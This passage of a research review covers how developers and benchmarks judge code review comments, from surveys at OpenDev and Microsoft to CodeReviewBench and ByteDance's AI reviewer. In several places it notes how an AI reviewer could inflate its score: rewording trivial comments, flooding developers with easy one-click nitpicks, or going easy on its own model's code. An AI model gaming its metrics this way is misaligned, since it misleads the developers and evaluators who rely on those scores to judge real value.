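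Turzo and Bosu then surveyed OpenDev developers and received 160 usable replies to 3,178 delivered invitations. Respondents rated 16 types of comment from 1 to 5 after reading a short definition of each. They also rated 32 real comments, two of each type, from 1 to 10, as if they had written the code. The table gives both sets of ratings for nine of the types, with the second set halved to fit the same scale.

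| Type of comment | Rating from definition | Rating of two examples | Share of the 2,500 comments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Functional defect (missing or wrong functionality) | 4.50 | 4.26 | 0.5% |
| Validation (such as failing to catch invalid input) | 3.81 | 4.50 | 3.7% |
| Logical error | 4.51 | 3.71 | 2.3% |
| Alternative solution | 4.12 | 3.88 | 8.5% |
| Question | 4.08 | 3.89 | 13.6% |
| Documentation | 3.83 | 3.63 | 33.3% |
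| Naming | 3.11 | 3.75 | 3.5% |
| Praise | 2.99 | 3.07 | 4.2% |
| Layout | 3.12 | 2.71 | 3.9% |

Functional defects had the highest average across the two ratings, but only 12 of the 2,500 comments reported one. A third of the comments were about documentation. Questions were rated much more favorably than at Microsoft, and some respondents explained that a good question can lead to improvements. The set-up may also have contributed, because the Microsoft developers were rating questions about their own code, which they had to spend time answering, while the OpenDev respondents only had to imagine being in that position.

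These ratings separate more useful comments from less useful ones, but not by much. For a later statistical analysis, Turzo and Bosu gave each useful comment the average rating of the two examples of its type, and each comment that was not useful a zero. A comment reporting a functional defect gets 4.26 and a naming remark 3.75. In the invented example, these weights would give critic A a recall of 22% and critic B 78%, almost the same as without weighting. Nobody asked the developers how many naming remarks they would give up for one report of a defect, so the ratio between two ratings can't be read as the relative value of the comments.

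The type of a comment is also a rough guide to its importance. Respondents rated logical errors highest when they saw only the definition, but they rated the two examples of logical errors slightly lower than the two naming remarks. Turzo and Bosu think that some respondents considered those errors less severe. There were only two examples per type, so different examples could have changed the order. Still, the result is plausible, because some logical errors are harmless and a misleading name can lead the next programmer to delete the wrong data.

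The survey also asked developers to describe a useful review in their own words. They most often mentioned finding defects (44%) and improving the quality of the code (43%), but 28% mentioned how a review is worded, for example that it should be respectful, constructive or easy to understand.

### Automatic usefulness classifiers

Language seems to matter for what code authors do as well as for what they say they like. *A dataset for identifying actionable feedback in collaborative software development* (Meyers, Munaiah and colleagues, 2018) covers about 1.6 million reviewer comments from Chromium, the project behind Google's Chrome browser. Authors could click "Done" in response to a comment, and they did this for 43% of the comments. The researchers checked 700 of these and found a matching code change for 97%. They also found evidence of action for 61% of 2,047 comments with no "Done",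 which suggests that authors acted on nearly 80% of all comments.

Meyers and colleagues then trained a classifier to recognise acted-on comments from linguistic features such as politeness, formality and sentence complexity. Given one comment that was acted on and one that wasn't, it should rank the acted-on comment higher about 85% of the time. Politeness and formality were among the most informative features, and acted-on comments also tended to be shorter and less hesitant. The classifier never saw the code, so it could not check whether a problem was real or serious. The link with politeness may not be causal, since "please remove this space" is both polite and easy to act on. But if wording does influence whether programmers act on a comment, an AI reviewer could raise its usefulness score just by rewording its trivial comments.

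More powerful language models have improved these classifiers only to a limited extent. *Hold On! Is My Feedback Useful?* (Ahmed and Eisty, 2025) compared many methods on labelled comments from Chromium, OpenDev and four commercial projects, using only the text of each comment. OpenAI's GPT-4o, with further training for the task, did best overall. It was 84% accurate on the OpenDev comments, but calling every comment useful would have been 82% accurate, and GPT-4o identified only about a quarter of the comments that were not useful.

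Classifiers also transferred badly between projects. Ahmed and Eisty tested this with a simpler method based on the words in a comment. When they trained it on the OpenDev comments, it averaged no better than chance on the other two sets. The word "nit" counted towards a comment being useful in the classifier trained on Chromium, but against it in the one trained on OpenDev. The projects had different labelling rules, and developers were not the main source of the labels in any of them.

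Researchers nevertheless use such classifiers to measure new projects. In *Characterizing the Usefulness of Code Review Comments in Scientific Software*, Ahmed and Eisty (2026) applied one from their earlier work to 164,708 comments, and it classed 79% as useful. Their examples of useful comments include "nit: trivial braces can be omitted" and "acknowledged." The reviewer marked the first as trivial, and the second isn't a criticism. They note that the results resemble those from Microsoft, but the developers of the scientific software didn't rate the comments, so the resemblance is weak evidence that the labels are right.

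Another approach is to classify comments by type instead of giving them a yes-or-no label. Nguyen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring the Potential of Large Language Models in Fine-Grained Review Comment Classification*, had language models sort OpenDev comments into 17 types, most of which developers rated in the OpenDev survey. The best model, Llama 3.1 405B, had an average F1 of 46 out of 100. The models beat an earlier classifier on the five most useful types. They were particularly good at recognising remarks on layout, which developers rated lowest. Newer models may well be more accurate, but even perfect sorting wouldn't capture differences in importance between comments of the same type.

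Usefulness labels matter more when they influence what reviewers write. *Exploring the Advances in Identifying Useful Code Review Comments* (Ahmed and Eisty, 2023) describes an application at Samsung's research centre in Bangladesh that rewards reviewers for useful feedback. If such a system counts nitpicks as useful, reviewers can easily earn rewards by writing more of them.

The same problem could affect AI reviewers. *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* proposes a "Usefulness Measurement Agent" to check comments from both people and AI. The paper treats trivial style comments as not useful, whereas the Microsoft labels count them as useful. An agent trained on labels like Microsoft's would therefore approve many of the comments it was supposed to stop.

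### Faults nobody raised

These studies can show which comments authors welcome and which they act on, but authors can misjudge them. Under the OpenDev rule, a correct warning counts as not useful if the author mistakenly calls it invalid, even if users later run into the bug.

A larger gap is that every study here covers only comments that a reviewer wrote, so the share of useful comments measures a form of precision but not recall. Asking the code's author wouldn't help, because the author usually missed the same faults the reviewer did.

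Reviewers often miss bugs. Ahmed and Eisty cite a study of Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, in which reviewers missed bugs in 54% of the changes they reviewed. Even a perfect classifier of the comments on those changes would not have revealed the bugs.

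## How a reviewer's experience affects the value of comments

Software that suggests reviewers for a code change usually looks for people who have edited or reviewed the same files. *A Systematic Literature Review and Taxonomy of Modern Code Review* (2021) supports this practice, concluding from two studies that reviewers who know the code better are more likely to give useful feedback. Later research on OpenDev did not find this link for individual files. It is also unclear whether experienced reviewers find more important faults or just make fewer mistakes.

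### Familiarity with the file

The largest effect appears in the 1.5 million Microsoft comments that Bosu and colleagues automatically classified as useful or not. When people reviewed a file for the first time, 32% to 37% of their comments were useful, depending on the project, compared with 65% to 71% when they had reviewed the file before. The share rose until about the fifth review, then levelled off between 70% and 80%.

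Having edited the file before made less difference. It raised the share of useful comments from 60% to 71% at Bing and from 66% to 74% at Azure, but only from 62% to 63% at Exchange. People who had edited a file ten times did no better than people who had edited it once. Bosu and colleagues think this is because many teams have new developers review code before they change it, so most people already know a file by the time they first edit it.

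Time at the company increased the share of useful comments as well, mainly in the first year. The share rose from 60% to 70% at Visual Studio and from 62% to 67% at Bing, then stayed fairly stable. Exchange again showed no clear trend. Being on the same team as the code's author made almost no difference.

Bosu and colleagues suggest that first-time reviewers ask questions to understand the code and report problems based on wrong assumptions. Microsoft's developers didn't consider such questions useful, so part of the gap between first-time and returning reviewers comes from how usefulness was defined. Unfamiliarity with the code also can't explain most of the useless comments. About 65% of all comments were useful, close to the figure for returning reviewers, so first-time reviewers must have written a fairly small share of the comments.

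The effect was much weaker at another company. *Predicting Usefulness of Code Review Comments using Textual Features and Developer Experience* (Rahman, Roy and Kula, 2018) studied 1,116 comments and counted a comment as useful if it led to a code change within ten lines. Reviewers who had reviewed the file before wrote 87.2% of the useful comments and 84.5% of the others, so about 56% of their comments were useful, compared with 51% of those from first-time reviewers of the file. Comments from reviewers who had edited the file were useful slightly less often than comments from those who hadn't (54% against 57%).

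Rahman and colleagues describe the relation between reviewing experience and usefulness as non-linear. Experience distinguished useful from useless comments at the lower end of its range but not at the upper end, which fits the levelling-off at Microsoft. The most experienced quarter of reviewers wrote 160 useful comments and 126 useless ones, so 56% were useful, the same as the average for all comments.

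Experience still helped predict usefulness. A model that used only measures of the reviewer's experience was 65% accurate, compared with 57% for one that used only features of the text and 56% for calling every comment useful. However, Rahman and colleagues split the comments at random, so the same reviewers probably appeared in both the training and the test data. The model may partly have learned to recognise individuals from their records.

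### The OpenDev result

Turzo and Bosu used a regression to estimate how strongly each of 15 factors is associated with the usefulness score when the others stay the same. The score is based on developers' ratings of each type of comment. The reviewer's coding experience had the clearest positive association (p = 0.0001). There was no detectable association with the number of times the reviewer had reviewed the file (p = 0.63) or the share of its code they had written (p = 0.55).

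Turzo and Bosu measured coding experience as the number of files a reviewer had submitted to the codebase being studied. This measure reflects broad knowledge of the project as well as programming skill, and a skilled programmer from elsewhere would start at zero. It is therefore misleading to summarise the finding, as people sometimes do, as general experience mattering and specific experience not mattering.

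The effect was also small. A tenfold increase in coding experience was associated with a rise of 0.13 points, on a scale where useful comments scored between 2.7 and 4.5. Comments from a reviewer who had submitted 1,000 files would score about 0.27 points higher than comments from one who had submitted ten. All 15 factors together predicted the scores only slightly better than the average score alone.

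Several differences in method could explain why file experience mattered so much at Microsoft and not at OpenDev:

- **Other experience.** Turzo and Bosu compared reviewers with similar experience of the project. Bosu and colleagues looked at each factor separately, so their figures for file experience may include the benefit of knowing the project as a whole.
- **Questions.** At OpenDev, a useful question scored higher than a useful remark on documentation. Newcomers who asked many questions therefore lost less than they would have at Microsoft.
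- **The shape of the effect.** Turzo and Bosu tested for a steady gain with each tenfold increase in earlier reviews. This could partly miss a benefit that comes almost entirely from the first review or two.

Sample size is a less convincing explanation. The OpenDev sample had only 2,500 comments, but its margin of error rules out a gain of more than about 0.09 points for a tenfold increase in earlier reviews of the file.

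The two studies also had different results on how a reviewer's tenure affects the usefulness of comments. At OpenDev, reviewers who had been with the project longer wrote slightly less useful comments. Turzo and Bosu traced this to casual contributors who had joined years earlier but had submitted little code since, a group that hardly exists in a company.

### Weightier faults or fewer mistakes

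Turzo and Bosu's second regression, on the type of comment, suggests that experienced reviewers are more useful mostly because they make fewer false points. They apparently raise minor matters about as often as other reviewers. With a tenfold increase in coding experience, the odds of a false point relative to a report of a functional fault fell by 16%, but there was no detectable shift from remarks about documentation or tidier code to functional faults.

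In this analysis, reviewers who had written more of a file were less likely to start a discussion instead of reporting a functional fault. Discussions included questions and praise, so this result fits Bosu and colleagues' explanation that people unfamiliar with a file ask more questions about it.

*Leveraging Reviewer Experience in Code Review Comment Generation* (Lin, Thongtanunam and colleagues, 2024) found a clearer difference in what reviewers raise. The study compared 88 GitHub comments from very experienced reviewers with 88 from people who had never contributed to or reviewed the project. The experienced reviewers focused more on functional defects, missing checks and logical errors, while the newcomers focused more on naming and layout. The functional faults that newcomers reported were mostly obvious slips, such as a stray semicolon inside brackets. By contrast, one experienced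 reviewer warned that making two calls in the wrong order would violate the HTTP/2 standard, which governs how browsers and servers communicate.

The comparison used extreme cases. Reviewers counted as experienced only if they had commented on at least 63% of the project's past pull requests and met other conditions. Only 232 of about 141,000 comments came from such reviewers. Reaching 63% is easier in a project with few reviewers, so some of the difference may come from the projects rather than from experience.

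In *How Does Code Reviewing Feedback Evolve?*, Wen, Lamothe and McIntosh (2022) analysed the topics of almost 250,000 comments from OpenDev's Nova project and a project at the technology company Dell EMC. As Dell EMC's reviewers gained experience, they gave more project-specific technical feedback but also more feedback on code style, at a time when senior developers were helping many new colleagues settle in. A comment on style may matter little to the change under review but keep the author from repeating the mistake in later changes.

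The evidence is mixed on whether experienced reviewers explain their comments more often. Lin and colleagues found that very experienced reviewers did so more often than newcomers, by 34 percentage points. *Explaining Explanations* (Widyasari, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) found no significant difference in how often novices and experienced reviewers gave explanations, but experienced reviewers more often cited a rule or described what might go wrong later. The study covered only comments that Bosu and colleagues' decision tree classed as useful, which may have removed many of the novices' unexplained comments.

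None of these comparisons covers faults that reviewers missed. Lin and colleagues cite earlier research that comes closer to measuring recall, and its results favour experienced reviewers. Parts of a program were more likely to contain defects if their reviewers had little experience of writing or reviewing that code. This doesn't prove that experience was the cause, since projects may assign experienced reviewers to the parts that are already best maintained.

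### Training models on experienced reviewers' comments

If experts write better comments, a model might improve by imitating them more closely. CodeReviewer, a small language model from 2022, learned to write comments by imitating reviewers on GitHub, and every comment counted equally in its training. In *Improving Automated Code Reviews*, Lin, Treude and Thongtanunam (2024) instead repeated comments from experienced reviewers in the training data. They defined experienced reviewers as those responsible for at least 5% of a project's code changes, its reviews, or both.

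On 100 test cases, the original model produced 40 comments that applied to the code, and the new versions produced 43 to 45. Comments that suggested a solution rose from 22 to between 32 and 34. But the two raters agreed only weakly on which comments applied (0.12 to 0.35 after correcting for chance, where 1 is perfect). The small gain in applicable comments disappeared when the team repeated the experiment with recalculated records of experience, as the original model produced 42 and the new versions 38 to 44.

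The follow-up by Lin, Thongtanunam and colleagues replaced the 5% cut-off with a continuous weight. During training, a model predicts each word of a human comment and receives a penalty, called the loss, when it gives the right word a low probability. Lin and colleagues multiplied this loss by a weight based on the reviewer's experience:

loss = e^(1 + s) × Σ −log P(next word | code, earlier words)

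Each comment is weighted by e^s, where s is the reviewer's share of the project's past work, from 0 to 1, and e is about 2.72. A comment from someone who had done half the work counts about 1.65 times as much as one from a newcomer, and a comment from someone who had done all of it counts about 2.72 times as much. In one example from the data, a reviewer who had reviewed 37% of the past pull requests affecting a folder warned that a missing value would crash the program. Another reviewer, who had reviewed none, said a full stop would look better than a semicolon. With s based on reviews in the folder, the first comment counts about 1.45 times as much as the second.

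Lin and colleagues trained 12 versions of the model by calculating the share in four ways (from writing code, reviewing it, the average of the two, or the larger of the two) at three levels (the whole project, the top-level folder, and the file's own folder). The table compares two of the versions that used the file's own folder with the original model and the human comments on the same 100 code changes. The human comments count as applicable by definition.

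| Number of comments out of 100 | Original model | Weighted by writing | Weighted by average of writing and reviewing | Human reviewers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applies to the code | 42 | 53 | 46 | 100 |
| Makes the same point as the human comment | 20 | 19 | 22 | 100 |
| Reports a functional problem | 7 | 13 | 16 | 35 |
| Concerns documentation | 0 | 4 | 1 | 7 |
| Concerns naming | 7 | 8 | 7 | 12 |
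| Concerns layout | 6 | 4 | 3 | 5 |

The version with 16 functional comments had the most of the 12, and was the only one with a statistically significant gain. Choosing the best of 12 overstates the method's benefit, but all 12 made more functional comments than the original model, averaging 11 compared with its 7. Weighting by experience therefore probably shifts a model towards more important subjects. Functional problems made up 17% of the original model's applicable comments and 35% of the best version's, the same as in the human comments.

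Accuracy improved less. Each of the 12 versions produced 17 to 23 comments that made the same point as the human reviewer, compared with 20 from the original model. The number of applicable comments ranged from 37 to 54. For the version that raised the most functional problems, more than half of the comments still didn't apply to the code.

The most local measure of experience worked best. Versions weighted by work on the file's own folder averaged 13 functional comments, compared with about 10 for versions weighted by work on the whole project. This fits poorly with the OpenDev result, but 100 test cases are too few to settle the question.

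Some later projects judge comments directly instead of relying on who wrote them. *Leveraging Reward Models for Guiding Code Review Comment Generation* (2025) trains a model to write comments, then trains it further with a reward model that scores each comment on chosen criteria. *Balancing Usefulness and Naturalness* (2026) describes using a language model to curate review comments. With direct scoring, a newcomer's good comment can score well and an expert's trivial one poorly, but only if the criteria distinguish important comments from merely acceptable ones.

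### Project knowledge in AI reviewers and their raters

CodeReviewer's input was only a small section of changed code. An experienced reviewer may also know, for example, why the team rejected a simpler design two years ago. One OpenDev developer mentioned this kind of knowledge when describing useful reviews. A model trained to imitate such a reviewer can learn which subjects to raise without learning the facts behind the comments. This may be why the weighted models raised more functional problems but matched the human reviewer's point no more often.

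Newer AI reviewers can search a whole codebase and its past reviews if the team gives them access. Without that access, an AI reviewer approaches every change as a first-time reviewer would, and it won't improve after five reviews as Microsoft's developers did. If the OpenDev result is the better guide, records of the project's conventions and design decisions would help more than the history of the file being changed.

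People who rate AI comments need project knowledge too. Lin and colleagues' two raters were doctoral students who had worked as software engineers. Their disagreements about whether a comment applied most often involved comments that required more context or knowledge of the project. One AI comment suggested renaming `fc_fit_scheduler` to `BasicTrainScheduler`, which looked reasonable, but the project used Python, whose style guide advises against that capitalisation for a method. A rater who didn't check would have given the model credit for bad advice. A rater could also dismiss good advice, since a warning about an old design constraint can look trivial or false to an outsider.

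In *Automated Code Review Using Large Language Models at Ericsson* (2025), eight of the company's own expert developers marked which parts of AI reviews of its code were relevant. They could recognise problems that an outsider would miss, but their time was limited, and the survey covered only ten pieces of code.

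## Which AI comments developers act on

CodeReviewBench, which Zhang and colleagues published in November 2026, judges AI comments by what the pull request's author does next, since outside raters may lack project knowledge. A comment counts as useful if the author changed the code to address it, and not if the author ignored it. Zhang and colleagues call this signal revealed preference, a term from economics for inferring what people value from what they choose. Microsoft's change trigger used a similar idea but checked only whether a nearby line had changed, whereas CodeReviewBench has an AI model read both the comment and the later edits.

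### How CodeReviewBench works

Every day, a program searches GitHub's public record of activity for pull requests with comments from any of 25 AI review tools. It samples up to 500 per tool, downloads the code, comments and later edits, and puts them in order of time. It scores only merged pull requests, because what happens to an abandoned change says little about the comments on it. A judge model, meaning an AI model that grades critiques, then takes three steps:

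1. It reads the code as the tool saw it and lists every suggestion that asks for a change, leaving out praise and summaries. It gives each suggestion a type, such as bug or style, and a severity from low to critical.
2. It reads the edits made after the review and lists each problem they fixed. Its instructions say to skip changes that only affect formatting, unless they fix a real problem.
3. It matches suggestions to fixes. A suggestion counts as acted on if it raised substantially the same concern as a fix, even if it caught only part of the problem.

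Precision is the share of a tool's suggestions that match a fix. Recall is the share of the fixed problems that the tool had pointed out. Zhang and colleagues average both over pull requests, so a pull request with twenty suggestions counts as much as one with two. They have judged more than 500,000 pull requests this way, and 18 tools had enough data for stable scores.

The reference list for recall is unusual because it contains only what somebody fixed after the review. Suppose critics A and B from the invented example each review a separate copy of the faulty change, and the author fixes only the correct points. The author fixes all four of critic B's trivial suggestions, so B's precision and recall are both 100%. Critic A reports the leak of private files, which the author fixes, and makes one false point, which the author ignores. Its recall is also 100%, but its precision is 50%. B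 therefore has an F1 of 1 and A has 0.67. Missing the leak doesn't lower B's score, because nobody else noticed it in B's copy either. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the benchmark never counts problems that both the developer and the reviewer missed.

### When nobody responds

More than half of the pull requests show no human activity after the AI review. The comments may have been useless, or the developer may never have read them.

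To deal with this, Zhang and colleagues drop pull requests opened by bots, use at most 50 from any combination of author, project and tool, and require at least one human comment or edit after the review. These filters keep 41% of the pull requests, and the last one removes the most. Average precision is almost the same without that last filter (59.2% instead of 59.6%), but this is weak evidence about the silent pull requests, because dropping the filter adds only about 10,600 to the 88,155 that receive a score. Most silent pull requests contain no fixes to match, so they have no score either way.

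The filter also affects some ways of working more than others. Depending on the tool, people respond to between 32% and 61% of reviewed pull requests. Zhang and colleagues say the tools with low response rates typically run inside automated pipelines, while those with high rates are stand-alone reviewers that invite a response. The benchmark therefore has the least evidence about projects where AI agents do most of the work, although critics may matter most there because few people are checking it.

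### Agreement with experts

Zhang and colleagues compared the scores with expert judgement in two ways. In the first, experts assessed 150 comments from 11 tools without seeing how the developers had responded, and judged that 60.7% identified real problems. Tools whose comments the experts judged more accurate tended to have higher precision in the benchmark (ρ = 0.69, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation). The samples for individual tools were small, and four tools had only six to eight comments each.

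This correlation supports the claim that developers act more on comments about real problems. It doesn't show that they act more on important ones, because the expert ratings in this comparison measured accuracy.

The second comparison used a reference list of 136 problems that experts had identified in 50 pull requests. Every tool reviewed the same pull requests, which is impossible with the GitHub data. The two precision rankings of 11 tools agreed about as well as in the first comparison (ρ = 0.69, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.12 to 0.94). The F1 rankings showed almost no correlation (ρ = −0.05).

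Zhang and colleagues expected precision to carry over between the two settings better than recall. A suggestion of little value lowers precision in both, since developers tend to ignore it and experts tend to leave it off their list. Recall depends more on who decides what the tool should have found. A developer might postpone fixing a fault that the experts listed, or fix something specific to the project that no outsider would list.

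F1 also measures something different in each setting, because it stays close to the smaller of precision and recall. In the GitHub data, precision averaged about 1.5 times recall, so F1 mostly follows recall. With the expert list, precision was about 0.8 times recall, so F1 follows precision more closely. Tools with high precision often have low recall, and vice versa, so the two F1 rankings can be unrelated. The rankings agree more when the F-score gives precision more weight, with a correlation of 0.55 at β = 0.5 and 0.66 at β = 0.3.

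The expert list isn't a perfect standard either. It omitted 41 concerns that at least three independent tools raised. Some of these were real bugs, such as unfiltered web content that could let an attacker run code in a visitor's browser. All the tools missed six of the problems on the list, four of which were minor style issues.

The list builds on data from Greptile and Augment, which both sell review tools that the benchmark ranks, and an employee of each company is a co-author. Most of the other authors work at Martian, which funded the research and maintains the benchmark. They audited and revised the companies' data and published their code and prompts. Neither company's tool ranks first overall, but the companies' involvement could still have had a subtler influence on which problems made the list.

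### How β changes the ranking

The table shows the top five of 15 tools in spring 2026 at three values of β, with F-scores in per cent.

| Rank | β = 0.5 (favours precision) | β = 1 | β = 2 (favours recall) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Cubic (67.2) | Cubic (57.6) | CodeRabbit (50.8) |
| 2 | Greptile (60.9) | Qodo (53.0) | Cubic (50.5) |
| 3 | Gemini (59.5) | Gemini (52.8) | Qodo (49.3) |
| 4 | Cursor (57.5) | CodeRabbit (52.3) | Sourcery (48.4) |
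| 5 | Qodo (57.3) | Claude (51.9) | Claude (48.2) |

Only Cubic and Qodo are in all three lists. About 73% of Greptile's suggestions led to a fix, but they covered only 37% of the problems that developers fixed (its recall). CodeRabbit's figures were 55% and 50%, so it does better when recall counts for more. A team that wants few interruptions could reasonably choose a different tool from one that wants broad coverage. None of the three rankings accounts for severity.

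### Easy to fix or important

Developers may act on suggestions because they are easy to implement rather than because they matter. Zhang and colleagues raise this objection themselves, and note that no check of the benchmark's internal consistency could detect it.

A developer will usually make a fix when its benefit seems greater than the effort. Accepting a better variable name may take one click, so a tiny benefit is enough. Closing a leak may require redesigning how the program checks permissions, and the developer may leave that for a separate pull request, where CodeReviewBench can't detect it. Acting on a comment therefore suggests that the benefit exceeded the effort, but doesn't show by how much.

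Some evidence suggests that developers act more often on comments that are easy to apply. Cynthia, Widyasari and colleagues (2026), in *Go Home Copilot, You're Drunk*, studied 54,713 comments by Cursor, GitHub's Copilot and OpenAI's Codex in 341 projects. They counted a comment as useful if a person marked its discussion as resolved or said the problem was fixed. By this measure, 75.5% of comments with ready-made replacement code were useful, compared with 64.6% of the others. Ready-made code was the strongest predictor of usefulness they found, though it may partly be a sign that the problem was simple.

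Developers acted on 83.7% of the comments that gave no explanation, the highest rate of any group. Most of these comments concerned documentation, layout or naming, where the reason is often obvious. Overall, the figures work out at about 67% for comments on functional faults and 74% for comments on documentation, structure and other aspects of maintainability. But Cynthia and colleagues could predict only slightly better than chance which comments developers would act on, so most of the variation comes from something they didn't measure.

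Data from ByteDance, the company behind TikTok, show the opposite pattern. In *BitsAI-CR*, Sun, Xu and colleagues (2025) describe the company's own AI reviewer, which more than 12,000 people there used each week. They track its "outdated rate", the share of comments seen by developers where at least one flagged line later changed. Weighted by how common each category of comment is, the rate averages about 27% for code defects and 21% for maintainability and readability.

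Individual categories are less consistent. Spelling errors had a rate of 31.5%, compared with 18.9% for errors in an algorithm or business logic and 17.9% for faults in how a program coordinates simultaneous tasks. A preference for easy fixes could explain this difference, but developers evidently consider more than effort. Comments on naming conventions are also easy to act on, yet they had a rate of only 5.9%, while null pointer errors, where a program tries to use a value that doesn't exist, had a rate of 27.6%.

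Comparing broad types of comment can hide these differences. Atlassian's *What is Rovo Dev Code Reviews?*, about the company's own AI reviewer, puts security vulnerabilities and documentation in the same category, maintainability. If developers act on a high share of maintainability comments, that could be entirely because of the documentation comments.

CodeReviewBench's severity labels allow a more direct test. If importance strongly influenced which suggestions developers act on, precision should rise with severity. It was instead between 60% and 63% at every level, so developers were about as likely to act on a low-severity suggestion as on a critical one. This might be because critical warnings are more often false, or because the judge model assigns severity badly. Whatever the reason, a typical minor suggestion adds about as much to a tool's score as a typical critical one.

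Recall also varied little with severity, at 35.4% for low-severity problems and 37.7% for critical ones. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the tools are not much better at finding critical bugs than minor ones. They attribute the slightly lower figure for minor problems to taste, since some teams welcome style comments and others dismiss them even when they are correct. Users can filter the public rankings by severity, but the main scores don't give minor suggestions less weight.

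Zhang and colleagues' main reply to the objection is that the precision rankings agree with the experts. They also argue that a tool that flooded developers with trivial suggestions would lose precision, because developers would learn to ignore it. That may well happen with a tool that is mostly noise, but one that offers a few trivial suggestions, each with a one-click fix, could keep its precision high. As a further safeguard, they point to the experts' ratings of whether comments were actionable. The experts said yes for 148 of the 150 comments, so these ratings can hardly separate good tools from bad ones. Zhang and colleagues accept that some gap will always remain between what developers act on and what is valuable, and advise against choosing a tool on these scores alone.

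The gap matters more when companies use developers' actions to shape an AI reviewer. When one of ByteDance's review rules produces accurate comments but has a persistently low outdated rate, Sun and colleagues consider removing it. They aim for a rate of around 25%. Removing such rules can reduce nitpicks, such as a complaint about writing the number 100 directly in the code, which one user disliked even though the complaint followed the coding standard. But comments about SQL injection, a flaw that can let attackers read or alter a database, had a rate of only 11.5%. They made up less than 0.1% of all comments, so the figure is uncertain. If those comments were accurate, the same procedure could remove them too.

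Training a model on developers' actions carries a similar risk. Zhang and colleagues trained a small model to prefer suggestions that developers had acted on over those they had ignored. It reached an F1 of 0.56, compared with 0.50 when they reversed the preferences, but the difference is uncertain because there were only 60 test cases. The F1 measures agreement with developers' actions, so a model that had learned to suggest easy fixes would also score well.

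### What counts as acting on a comment

Published rates of action on AI comments run from under 1% to over 70%, partly because researchers count different things. Zhong, Noei and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review*, use one of the stricter definitions, counting a change only if it addresses the comment and is still there when the author merges the pull request. In the 300 GitHub projects they studied, developers adopted 16.6% of AI code suggestions, compared with 56.5% of human ones. *Does AI Code Review Lead to Code Changes?* (2025) found a similar gap for earlier tools.

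*Automated Code Review In Practice* (2024) uses one of the loosest definitions of acting on a comment. It covers an AI reviewer at the appliance maker Beko, where developers had to label each comment before merging. They marked 73.8% of comments as "Resolved", but the share ranged from 55% to 90% between projects, and some developers may have used the label for comments they had not implemented.

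| Study | What counts as action | AI comments | Human comments |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Automated Code Review In Practice* | Developer chooses the label "Resolved" | 73.8% | not reported |
| Cynthia and colleagues | Someone marks the discussion as resolved | 54.8% to 72.9%, by tool | not reported |
| Trębacz and colleagues | Author addresses the comment with a code change | 52.7% | not reported |
| Sun and colleagues | A flagged line changes later | 26.7% (Go language) | 35% to 46% |
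| Zhong and colleagues | Project adopts the suggested change | 16.6% | 56.5% |
| *Does AI Code Review Lead to Code Changes?* | Code change follows a valid comment | 0.9% to 19.2%, by tool | 60% |

In all three studies that include human reviewers, developers acted on human comments more often than on AI comments. The human comments weren't necessarily better, because developers often need a human reviewer's approval to merge, and making a small change can be quicker than arguing about it. They can usually ignore an AI tool without consequences.

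Developers may also act on a comment without anyone marking it as resolved. Cynthia and colleagues read 470 discussions of comments that nobody had marked as resolved and found that the developer had accepted the comment in 114 of them. The most common reasons for rejection were that the code was deliberately written that way (112 discussions) and that the comment was wrong (67). In another 25, the developer postponed the change, often while agreeing with it. Treating all unresolved comments as useless puts wrong comments in the same category as good ones whose changes were postponed.

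Trębacz and colleagues use how often developers act on comments to check whether OpenAI's reviewer is too lenient towards code by its own underlying model. Developers changed the code after 46% of comments on pull requests written entirely by Codex, compared with 53% of comments on human-written pull requests. They take this as a sign that the reviewer is similarly effective on both, though they say that no clean direct measure exists. The comparison could reveal a reviewer that made many useless comments on its own model's code, but not one that failed to report serious faults. Developers also often make the changes with Codex's help, so some of these changes may show only that the fix was easy.

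Sometimes an AI comment leads to a code change without any person deciding to act on it. In *From Code Review Comments to Reuse in Production*, Asada, Nakasaka and colleagues (2026) studied Kleene, an AI reviewer they built at the Japanese company GA technologies. Kleene applies rules drawn from past human comments, and programmers run it before they open a pull request. In its automatic mode, it repairs the code itself and records the comment as fixed. Of 464 rules, 94 (20.3%) led to at least one comment with a recorded code change.

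Even those records don't show that the rule caused the change. In 58 of 190 cases with a recorded change, another of Kleene's AI reviewers had flagged the same line. Asada and colleagues also read 79 other comments that cited one of 12 rules, and 45 of them asked for no change. One pointed out duplicated code but requested nothing, because the team had already recorded the problem. Counting how often the tool cites a rule would make the rule look useful even when comments like this one ask for nothing.

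### Whether the fault was fixed

A code change made after a comment may not fix the problem, or a later change may bring it back. In *AI Code Review Requires Revision-Aware Evidence of Concern Resolution*, Alenezi (2026) argues that a claim that a problem is resolved should refer to one version of the code and come with evidence, such as a test. Someone should check again after a change to anything the evidence depends on.

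In Alenezi's example, a function should reject any quantity of zero or less, but a reviewer notices that it accepts −3. The developer first reformats the line without changing what the function does. The second edit rejects negative numbers but still accepts zero. The third fixes the fault by moving the check to another function, and the fourth breaks that function, so zero gets through again. A measure like ByteDance's outdated rate would record success after the first edit, and a test that tried only −3 would pass from the second edit onwards. CodeReviewBench's judge model should recognize that the reformatting fixes nothing, but it might well give credit for the second edit, because it reads the code without running it.

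Alenezi tested this on 441 artificial histories of small programs. Treating a problem as resolved once the commented line had changed was wrong in 72.9% of cases where the problem remained. Running three tests per problem, and repeating them whenever relevant code changed, cut this to 11%, compared with 30% when testing stopped after the first success. Alenezi designed the histories to include misleading edits, so these figures don't show how often such mistakes occur in real projects.

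Even tests don't always make clear what counts as a fix. Two AI agents separately wrote tests for the same comments, and Alenezi used one set to judge the other. Some of the remaining errors came from comments that the two agents had understood differently. Many comments can't be tested at all, including most of those on readability or design. A score that credited only tested fixes would therefore leave out many nitpicks, but also a correct warning that the whole design is wrong.

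## Expert ratings of AI and human criticism of scientific papers

Whether authors act on a point depends partly on how easy the problem is to fix. Experts who don't have to fix the problem can judge its importance more directly, though this takes far more work. In May 2026, Kim and colleagues published a study in which 45 scientists spent 469 hours rating 2,960 points from human and AI reviews of 82 papers.

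### How the scientists rated each point

The papers came from *Nature* and its sister journals, mostly *Nature Communications*, and covered the physical, biological and health sciences. The journals had published the human reviews, and the authors had posted their pre-review manuscripts, so human and AI reviewers criticised the same versions. Each scientist rated reviews of papers in their own subfield and needed about three hours per paper.

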